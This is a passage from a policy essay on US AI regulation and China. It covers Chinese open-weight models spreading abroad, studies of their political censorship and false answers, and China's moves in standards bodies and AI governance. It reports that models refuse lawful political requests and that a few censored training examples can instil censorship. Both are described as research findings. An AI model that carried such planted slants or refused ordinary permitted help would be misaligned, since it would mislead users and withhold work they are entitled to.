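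The withdrawal also stopped anyone from distilling the two models while they were offline, which would have slowed Chinese companies slightly, if it affected them at all. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable returned, and even by Moonshot's own figures, K3 beat Fable 5 on only a minority of benchmarks. Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.1, by early September. OpenAI waited 12 days for approval, much less time than registration typically takes in China.

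This evidence cannot rule out a small effect, because estimates of the lead differ by months. It also covers only a short ban. Rozenshtein warns that permanent controls on models' weights would make it very difficult for American companies to employ the foreign researchers they depend on. Such controls could reduce the lead by far more than 18 days.

### Rules and surprises

The case suggests that how a government restricts AI can matter as much as how long the restriction lasts. If a law delays a new model by a month, customers keep using the old one and can plan for the new one's release, whereas if the government withdraws a model they already use, their products may stop working the same day. A withdrawal can therefore damage customers' trust more than a delay, even when it sets developers back by less time.

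The senators tie this argument to competition with China. They warn that if cloud companies, hospitals or allied governments can't predict whether they will keep access to an American model, they "will plan around that uncertainty", perhaps by choosing a Chinese one. The senators want Congress to pass a public framework with clear standards, notice and a chance for companies to present technical evidence. Anthropic also asked for a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June some people in the industry were even longing for Biden-style regulation.

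There is good reason to give officials an emergency power, because dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, as Mythos's did, and officials can't wait for Congress while attackers use them. But that power can have limits. Conner proposes letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, as long as it discloses the decision and courts can review it. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish the technical abilities that concern it, so that every developer would know when a model might need a licence.

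Predictable rules have drawbacks too. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the same prospectus that warned about government actions also warned that tighter Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated countries grow faster. A clear rule that kept every powerful model off the market for a year would do more harm than an arbitrary order that lasted 18 days. But most American proposals would cause delays of a few weeks, and when delays are that short, foreign customers have more to fear from surprise than from the wait. Customers who want a model that Washington cannot switch off need one they can download, and the best downloadable models are Chinese.

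## Chinese open-weight models abroad and the censorship they carry

Downloadable models are the most direct way for Chinese AI to affect what people elsewhere read. A Chinese company trains a model under rules that require censorship, developers abroad build products on it, and people who have never heard of the company read the model's answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warned that widespread use of these models would embed Communist Party ideology in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

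### How widely people use them

Alibaba's Qwen models have spread furthest. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that 39% of the adapted models developers created on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the first half of 2025 were built on Qwen. Qwen's total downloads passed those of Meta's Llama that September. In October and November, developers downloaded one small version of Qwen more than 9.5 million times and built over 2,800 models on it, including a Brazilian legal research tool and a chatbot for Ugandan languages. Qwen was still the largest model family on the site in March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

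Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one company's automated systems might download a model thousands of times while another company downloads it once and serves millions of people. But The News reported that Chinese models also lead the rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

The evidence from particular regions is less complete. Colville and colleagues mention start-ups in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria that have built chatbots on Chinese models, and a Russian research firm's estimate that companies in Russia deploy Chinese models more than any others. In a survey of 292 European AI users, 87% said they would be willing to use a Chinese model, but that doesn't show that they do use one. Many people wouldn't know if they did, because the licences often let a company sell a product without disclosing which model it runs on.

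### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both under Republican chairmen, published the most detailed account of American use of Chinese models. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt these models, and looked closely at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor.

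Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely the models are used.

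The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment. Congress's intelligence specialists warned about it in 2012, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models will be harder to trace than equipment, since anyone can adapt and rename them. They recommend building American alternatives, finding out where Chinese models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation and agreeing on lasting rules with allies. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

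The comparison with Huawei only partly works. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Companies depend on China mainly for new versions. The committees point out that some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, which would be disruptive, but much less so than replacing equipment on thousands of phone masts.

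These uses also rarely involve subjects that China censors. A guest changing a booking or a programmer fixing a bug is unlikely to ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. But even ordinary requests can be refused. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The risk of censorship is greater when people use a Chinese model as a general source of information, such as in a chatbot for students or a search engine.

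### Why they choose Chinese models

The committees found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. They concluded that no American open-weight model matched that combination. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the committees' findings support the warning about costs.

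Companies have reasons besides price to choose Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini, and says DeepSeek's lower list price didn't help much once testers counted failed attempts. But nobody can download GPT-5-mini, so a company that wants to retrain a model on its own records or keep customers' data in its own building needs a model it can download. A Nigerian chief executive quoted by Colville and colleagues chose DeepSeek partly for local control over data.

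Developers also don't simply pick the most capable model. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, had only a tenth as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek's R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Kimi K2 Thinking is enormous and expensive to run, whereas the popular small version of Qwen fits on a single good graphics card.

### What the models refuse to say

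In their main study, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Pan and Xu generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

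The Chinese models also gave false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A user who hadn't heard of Liu might believe this, whereas a user who gets a refusal can at least tell that something is missing.

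Weaker technology can't explain all of this, because the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before China's 2023 rules on generative AI took effect. That fits the theory that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which may have made it more willing to answer. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved the cause. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

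*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition. The requests were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of the same requests about a foreign democracy. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it steered the user towards official channels.

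The models were more sensitive to organising than to criticism. They refused 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion and 60% of requests to mobilise people. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media had the same priority, often tolerating complaints but removing posts that might bring people together.

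For the argument about the global internet, the 24% matters more than the 86%, because people in Brazil are more likely to want help organising a petition in São Paulo than in Shanghai. If the Chinese models treat Brazil as they treated the foreign democracy in the test, they will sometimes refuse to help with ordinary democratic politics. The American models refused none of the foreign requests.

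CAISI, whose job includes checking foreign models for malign influence, asked models 190 open questions in English and Chinese and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as American models did, though the underlying percentages are less striking than "four times" suggests. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and the commerce secretary announced the results with the words "American AI dominates".

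| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu: refused questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese | 10% to 60% | 0% to 3% |
| Liu and colleagues: refused political requests about China | 86% | 23% |
| Liu and colleagues: refused the same requests about a foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| CAISI: repeated misleading party narratives in English | 5% (DeepSeek V3.1) | 2% to 3% |
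| CAISI: repeated misleading party narratives in Chinese | 12% (DeepSeek V3.1) | 2% to 3% |

### Language, topic and host

Users who write in Chinese usually get the most heavily censored answers. In a later CAISI test with more questions, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Chinese speakers in Malaysia, Canada or Taiwan may therefore be more exposed than anyone else outside China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* warns that models are exposing the diaspora to a form of manipulation that used to affect mainly people in China.

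Models don't always answer more freely in English, though. Colville and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model aggressively defended China's treatment of Xinjiang in English but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. Liu and colleagues found that the models refused requests about China less often in Chinese than in English but evaded far more of them, by sending users to official channels or heavily qualifying their help. These evasions made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so a test that counts only refusals will overstate how freely a model answers in Chinese.

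The original R1 censored a wide range of topics. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored every question on 66 of them. Even on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to a catastrophic famine around 1960, it answered only a third of the questions freely. They also collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but other models treated as harmless. When they translated these prompts, R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. In 97% of the English cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer praising or defending China; it rarely refused outright.

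Naseh and colleagues found this behaviour in the version of R1 that people download, so at least some of the censorship was in the model itself, not in a filter on DeepSeek's website. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) put 100 questions about China to R1 on DeepSeek's own service and to a copy hosted by Amazon, then measured how far the answers differed from those of other models. But only DeepSeek's service stood out. The two papers used different questions and measures, and a host can change how a model behaves, but neither clearly explains such opposite findings.

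A Chinese model that a developer downloads may not behave like the chatbot of the same name. The downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking was more censored than the one on Moonshot's international website. When Colville and colleagues tried the downloadable version on Hugging Face, it closely followed the Chinese government's positions on Xinjiang and Taiwan. The website version could search the internet, and it gave balanced answers to some of the same questions, citing Human Rights Watch among others. On other questions, it began an answer based on foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

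### Does retraining remove it?

Developers can remove most of the refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how people have done this to R1, either by training it further on factual answers to questions it used to refuse or by finding the parameters most closely linked to censorship and editing or deleting them. The model largely kept its other abilities in both cases. Perplexity, an American search company, published an uncensored version called R1-1776.

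Distilling a model can remove nearly all of its censorship, apparently without anyone intending it. The six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored no more than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts, probably because few of the answers they were trained on were political.

Putting censorship into a model is just as easy. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more likely to censor other Chinese topics, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. An American company that trained its model on a Chinese model's answers could unintentionally introduce the same censorship.

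A model can keep a subtler slant after it stops refusing questions. Colville and colleagues tested products from ten companies, including foreign ones that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of what they call "information guidance". One was a model that Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant, had built on Qwen. When the researchers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside China's denials, and in one answer wrote that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. It described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, as Chinese territory since ancient times when the question included their Chinese name.

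The researchers asked each question only three times, so these are examples, not rates. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence, paid for the study. But other evidence also suggests that the problem starts early in training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found signs of special treatment for China-sensitive topics in versions of Qwen and DeepSeek not yet trained to follow instructions. A developer who removes the refusals may therefore leave some of the slant behind.

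Most developers have little reason to remove the censorship from a Chinese model. Retraining takes time and money, and a company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries won't test it on Xinjiang. Some governments may want more censorship. Colville and colleagues cite cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local developers adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights. A government could do the same with an American open-weight model, so replacing Qwen with Llama would not protect people from censorship by their own governments.

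### The slant in American models

American models have political slants too. In 2024 David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, most of them American, and found that most of their answers were left of centre. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found that Meta's own chatbot answered questions about Meta differently from other models, while the open-weight version of the same model did not. They also cite reports that xAI's Grok avoided or reframed unflattering material about people connected with the company.

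American models respond more freely than Chinese ones to requests about China, but they are not neutral. In the study by Liu and colleagues, American models refused 23% of requests about political activity in China. Nearly all the refused requests were for help organising people, perhaps because the models classed organising there as dangerous for the user.

Chinese propaganda has also got into the data that American companies use. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million documents in one open training collection, or 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents, matched material from China's state-coordinated media. Commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Fortune (2026) points out that this doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies.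 China can influence models simply by filling the Chinese-language internet with its own media and deleting the alternatives.

The US government has also tried to shape what models say. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid, so officials had already taken a side on a question where they wanted models to be neutral. The AI Action Plan, published the same day, directed CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and its parent agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

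If it is wrong for a government to pressure companies over what their models say, it is wrong in both countries, but the Chinese government has more power over its companies. An American company can ignore the order, lose the federal contracts and still sell its chatbot to everyone else. A Chinese company that fails the political tests can't offer its model to the Chinese public. Americans can also switch to a chatbot with a different slant, while all Chinese developers work under the same list of forbidden subjects. Federal contracts are valuable, though, and an American company might change its model for everyone to avoid maintaining a separate version for the government.

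### Would American rules change any of this?

The timing doesn't support linking the spread of Chinese models to American regulation. Qwen's downloads overtook Llama's in September 2025, months before California's SB 53 became the first American frontier safety law to take effect. American frontier models were also several months ahead of Chinese ones throughout. Opponents of regulation still often connect the spread with Western rules. A report quoted in Fox News' *China has more info on Americans than the US government does*, for example, says Alibaba is "flooding global markets" while Western companies struggle with increasingly complex requirements.

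Delaying the next frontier model would do little to change these customers' choices, because a company that wants a free model to adapt on its own servers won't wait for GPT-6 or hurry to buy it. A long delay could have an indirect effect, though a delay of a few weeks would hardly be noticeable. American companies use their largest models to help train smaller, cheaper ones, so holding back the largest for long enough would eventually make the smaller ones worse too.

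Rules on American open-weight models could matter much more. The first month of gpt-oss suggests that many developers will use an American model if they can download a good one. A law that discouraged companies from publishing weights, as Meta feared SB 1047 would, could send those developers to Qwen and DeepSeek. The milder state laws that passed are unlikely to have that effect.

The House committees want more American open-weight models, but their report also contains the best argument for restricting some of them. The committees warn that a new model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. An equally capable American model would be just as dangerous once its weights were public.

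These aims conflict less than they seem to, because most of the models that spread Chinese censorship don't need to be dangerous. The Qwen model with 9.5 million downloads in two months is small and, by the standards of late 2026, weak. If a rule stopped companies from publishing only the models most useful for hacking or making weapons, they could still publish models that compete with that one. But the rule would leave the market for the most powerful downloadable models to Chinese companies, unless Beijing restricted those models too.

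## China's campaigns in internet standards and AI governance

Chinese models spread as individual developers adopt them, but China's government has also tried to change the rules that apply to everyone. It started long before ChatGPT, in the bodies that write technical standards, and later worked through its own AI organisation. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have sold surveillance and censorship systems to foreign governments. These campaigns test the argument's last two steps, that the leader in AI sets standards for other countries and that Chinese leadership would make the internet more authoritarian.

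### Two ways to make a standard

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has 194 member states. It also has more than 900 industry members, according to *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026), a paper that treats the ITU as a model for governing Mars. Member governments elect its leaders and negotiate its treaties, and each has one vote. Officials and company engineers draft its technical standards in study groups, which decide by consensus. These standards, called recommendations, become binding only when a country adopts them.

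The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's basic protocols, has no member states. Anyone can join a working group, and participants speak for themselves rather than for a government. The chairs look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes, and working code carries more weight than a participant's rank. *IETF protocol suite for the Internet of Things* (2020) explains that the IETF expects several implementations of a proposal to work together in practice before it can become a full internet standard.

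China's government prefers the ITU because governments have the last word there. Resentment of the existing arrangements is another reason. *The Prototype of Decentralized Multilateral Co-Governing Post-IP Internet Architecture* (2019), by engineers from Peking University, China's state telecoms companies and other institutions, complains that a "unilateralism IP network" denies most nations a share in governing cyberspace. The engineers tested a replacement in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and hoped it might become "a Chinese Solution to the world".

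The preference isn't exclusive, since Huawei's engineers are also among the most active participants at the IETF. China also doesn't control the ITU. A Chinese engineer, Houlin Zhao, led it from 2015 to 2022, but an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, then beat a Russian candidate to succeed him. In November 2026 she won a second term with 164 of the 173 votes cast (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*).

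### How "New IP" failed

Data crosses the internet in packets, each with a header that gives the sender's and recipient's addresses. The Internet Protocol (IP) sets the header's format, and routers use the addresses to pass the packet along. In September 2019 Huawei asked the ITU to start designing a successor to IP, which Huawei called New IP. China Mobile and China Unicom supported the proposal. The Internet Society, a non-profit group that supports the IETF, also listed China's industry ministry as a supporter in *Internet Way of Networking* (2020), but a later question-and-answer page from the Society names a research institute under the ministry instead.

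Besides addresses, a New IP packet header could have included a "contract", a set of instructions for the devices that handled the packet on its way, such as a deadline for delivery. *The Spectre of Surveillance and Censorship in Future Internet Architectures* (2024) points out that a censor could add contracts to passing packets to make routers send back tracking data, even from other countries. This doesn't prove that Huawei wanted New IP for that purpose. Foreign routers would have had to support New IP and obey the contracts, so the danger depended on how many countries adopted it. Russia was among the countries that backed the proposal.

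Huawei said that future services such as holographic calls and remote surgery would need the new design. The IETF's *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (March 2020) rejected the technical case almost point by point. The proposal claimed that the current network was designed only for telephones and computers, but billions of sensors and other simple devices were already using it. Some of the promised response times were physically impossible over long distances, since no signal can travel more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The IETF's main objection was that replacing IP from the top down would create "network islands" that could not easily communicate with each other.

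Huawei renamed the proposal "Future Vertical Communication Networks" that July without changing its substance. Two ITU study groups considered it in December. *Status update ITU discussions* (2021), by RIPE NCC, the body that distributes internet addresses in Europe, reports little support beyond the original proponents. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and all 27 EU countries objected, as did trade associations for the world's mobile operators and Europe's telecoms companies. Without consensus, the study groups could not take up the work or agree to keep discussing it.

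Huawei was then the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, with a strong position in 5G and the backing of the Chinese government, and a Chinese official was running the ITU. The proposal still failed, which counts against the idea that technological leaders get to set the standards. The European telecoms companies had a commercial reason to object, because a new protocol might have forced them to replace equipment before it had paid for itself. The consensus rule also helped the opponents, though the proposal had so little support that it would probably have lost a vote too.

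In 2021 the Internet Society found elements of New IP in several new ITU proposals, including one on "polymorphic networking" and another on security for services with guaranteed delivery times. Proposing components separately may be a better strategy than proposing a new internet, because dozens of governments will send experts to stop a new internet but far fewer will send anyone to a meeting about one component.

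### Standards for recognising faces

Chinese companies had more success with surveillance standards. In December 2019 the Financial Times described leaked ITU documents in which ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom proposed standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and surveillance in cities and vehicles. One draft listed the features a face database should store, including race and skin colour. Its suggested uses included police checks in public places and matching faces against a blacklist of fugitives. Human rights lawyers objected that this was policy rather than engineering. According to press reports at the time, Chinese companies had made every proposal on surveillance technology that the ITU received in three years, and the ITU had approved about half.

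These drafts didn't threaten anyone's network, so telecoms companies had no reason to oppose them, and Western governments paid them much less attention than New IP. But the standards could matter, because developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy when they lack the experts to write their own. In those countries, Chinese cameras may be the only ones that already meet the requirements.

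This episode fits the argument's fourth step much better than New IP does, because the Chinese companies that wrote standards for facial recognition were also among the best in the world at it. But there is no good evidence that the standards led any police force to buy a system it would not have bought anyway, and the technology was not a language model.

### Who buys surveillance

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, compares deals for facial recognition AI between 2008 and 2021 with trade in other advanced technologies. Chinese companies made 201 export deals and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China.

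Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies favor Chinese surveillance AI but not China's other advanced technologies, which they would also buy more of if they simply traded more with China. The study found no bias towards American AI either. So something about Chinese surveillance technology in particular attracts these governments, perhaps that Chinese companies developed it for a government with similar aims. *AI-tocracy*, a related study of China by the same economists, found that local governments bought more facial recognition after protests, and that the companies that won the contracts went on to innovate and export more.

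The timing of the foreign purchases suggests that the buyers had their own reasons. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest at home. The imports also coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions. The cameras didn't necessarily cause the decline, because a government frightened of protesters may both buy cameras and weaken the courts.

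In September 2025 Amnesty International, the Globe and Mail and several partners published an investigation of Geedge Networks, based on more than 100,000 leaked company documents. Geedge was founded in 2018 and has close links to Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall. It sells other governments a commercial version of that firewall. Its equipment sits in internet providers' data centres, where it inspects traffic, blocks websites and detects the virtual private networks (VPNs) people use to get around censorship. Operators can also trace activity to individual users. The documents show that Geedge had customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, where the military junta's system covered 13 internet providers.

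Pakistan is the most useful case for separating supply from demand, because its government wanted a firewall whoever supplied it. It was filtering the internet before Geedge arrived, with technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. When Sandvine withdrew in 2023, Geedge took over and reused some of Sandvine's equipment. Amnesty found that the new firewall also contained components from the American company Niagara Networks and the French company Thales.

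China's willingness to sell did matter, though. Democracies can put pressure on their own companies. In February 2024 the United States blacklisted Sandvine over its sales to Egypt, and the company later promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries. Such pressure achieves less when those countries can buy from Geedge instead. Chinese supply probably makes censorship cheaper and harder to prevent where governments already want it, but there is much less evidence that it makes governments want it. American rules on frontier AI would affect neither the supply nor the demand, because they would not apply to Chinese firewalls in countries such as Myanmar.

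### China's organisation for AI

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The same day, China's foreign ministry published the government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Its 13 points cover subjects such as data centres, training, energy use and safety. On standards, the plan supports the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, but does not list the IETF among them. It makes the United Nations the "main channel" for AI governance and calls for a system based on international law and respect for national sovereignty.

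Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, warn that democracies should read this language in light of what China does at home. They compared six AI powers and ranked China last for protecting free expression. They have a point about "sovereignty", which Chinese diplomats have long used to mean that other countries should not object to a government's control of its own internet. But the plan doesn't require anyone to censor, and much of it would be unremarkable in a European document. Its language would do more to protect governments that already censor than to persuade others to start.

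On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO, China's organization for global AI cooperation. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists 37 members by August. They include Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Senegal and Indonesia. No EU or G7 member has joined, nor has India. By ordinary population figures, the members have closer to 40% of the world's population than the nearly half given in a Chinese estimate that SESEC repeats. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

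The organization will have a council to make decisions, a secretariat to carry them out and a headquarters in Shanghai. It is independent of the UN (Caixin Global, 2026), although China insists that the UN should be the main channel. Its three priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine feature on the Shanghai conference where President Xi Jinping presented the organization, describes it as a body to standardise AI rules worldwide, which goes further than those priorities. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

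China appears to want countries to develop AI rules and standards together. Xi called at a conference for closer coordination of "governance rules and technical standards", according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) describes a new action plan from China's economic planning agency that includes a "Joint Development of Rules and Standards Initiative". Xi also attacked the "overstretching" of national security, an obvious reference to American export controls.

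So far the organization has done very little. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the then 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organization may become an important rule-making body, or it may mainly offer training courses and diplomatic ceremonies.

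### Adoption or absence

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-of-centre think tank, argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese rules might spread without anybody imposing them, because a country's standards follow from the technology it adopts. If a country buys cheap Chinese data centres, runs Chinese models in them and takes advice from Chinese consultants, the easiest way for it to write an AI law is to copy China's. Chinese models would already comply, while an American company would have to build a censored version, leave the market or accept the damage to its reputation.

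Their evidence includes more than $22 billion that Chinese companies have invested or contracted in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and is translating its technical standards for use in Southeast Asia. In 2025 it filed 505 proposals, many related to AI and the internet, with the two standards organizations that its action plan names alongside the ITU.

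This shows that China is trying hard, but it does not yet show that the method works. Spread evenly, $22 billion comes to about $200 million per country over nine years, which would buy only a fraction of one large AI data centre. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate about whether China's many proposals reflect real skill or an effort to submit as many as possible. Their most worrying prediction, that other countries will copy China's political tests for training data, is still conditional, and they name no country that has done so. Vietnam, Ethiopia and others censored the internet before they had Chinese AI, so a future censorship law there would not by itself show that adopting Chinese AI caused it.

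Another explanation is that China gains influence where Washington is absent. Wong and Fedasiuk also accept much of this. They complain that the Trump administration treats international bodies as an obstacle to innovation, and want it to compete in them instead. In the magazine feature, an American scholar at the Shanghai conference said, "We've completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China."

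The record of the standards bodies supports this explanation. The United States and its allies opposed New IP with technical arguments and won. They largely left the surveillance standards to Chinese companies, and about half of their proposals passed. The UN has since provided a clearer example. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI. The following February the General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Although US companies had the best AI models in the world, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against.

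Attending meetings is not enough to win other governments' support. At a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, American officials warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China promoted its cheap open models as a way to reduce inequality between countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as the voice of countries "being left behind in the AI race". If a government in Zambia or Laos wants computers and training, a warning about overregulation does little to help it.

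Two initiatives in November 2026 showed how much of AI governance is still unsettled. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Others will have to negotiate it because Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

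Like the United States, China was missing from the Paris Call, so it does not always step in where the United States is absent. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic also show one advantage of a lead in language models. Governments want promises from the companies that build the strongest models, and those companies are American. But the companies signed for themselves, and that gives Washington no say in what they promise.

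Guterres had also attended the signing in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called China's organization a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023 and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His presence gave the new body some of the UN's prestige without requiring any concession from China.

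At the ITU's four-yearly conference, held in Doha that same month, governments agreed to support international AI standards and to help developing countries benefit from AI (Gibson 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). This brings more AI work into the ITU, the kind of body China prefers, although an American leads it. Governments disagreed about how far the ITU should be involved in running the internet. Some wanted to reopen negotiations on its telecommunications treaty, which split the members in 2012, when 89 countries signed a revised version and the United States and more than 50 others did not. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the ITU did not say in its closing announcement how the dispute ended.

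If China's influence owes more to American absence than to other countries adopting its proposals, American regulation might increase American influence. A government looking for an AI law to copy can choose the European or Chinese one, but the United States has no federal equivalent. It could copy California's SB 53, as other American states have already done in part. Wong and Fedasiuk come close to this conclusion when they write that Washington must first decide how it thinks AI "should and shouldn't be regulated". An opponent of regulation could answer that a bad American law would spread as easily as a good one, and that a country can influence others by showing that light rules work.

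### American rules that restrict speech

American regulation could also make the internet less free on its own. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who work on free speech at Vanderbilt University, ranked the United States first among the six AI powers for protecting expression, but they worry about several of its laws. California, Minnesota and Texas have restricted political deepfakes with laws that can also apply to satire. A federal judge struck down California's, writing that the state could not "pre-emptively sterilize political content".

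Their less obvious example is Colorado's AI Act, which had not taken effect when they wrote in December 2025. The Act exempted a chatbot from some duties if its maker had a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content. The law did not define "harmful". A cautious company might therefore forbid anything that could offend somebody, and users would lose lawful speech that no official had banned.

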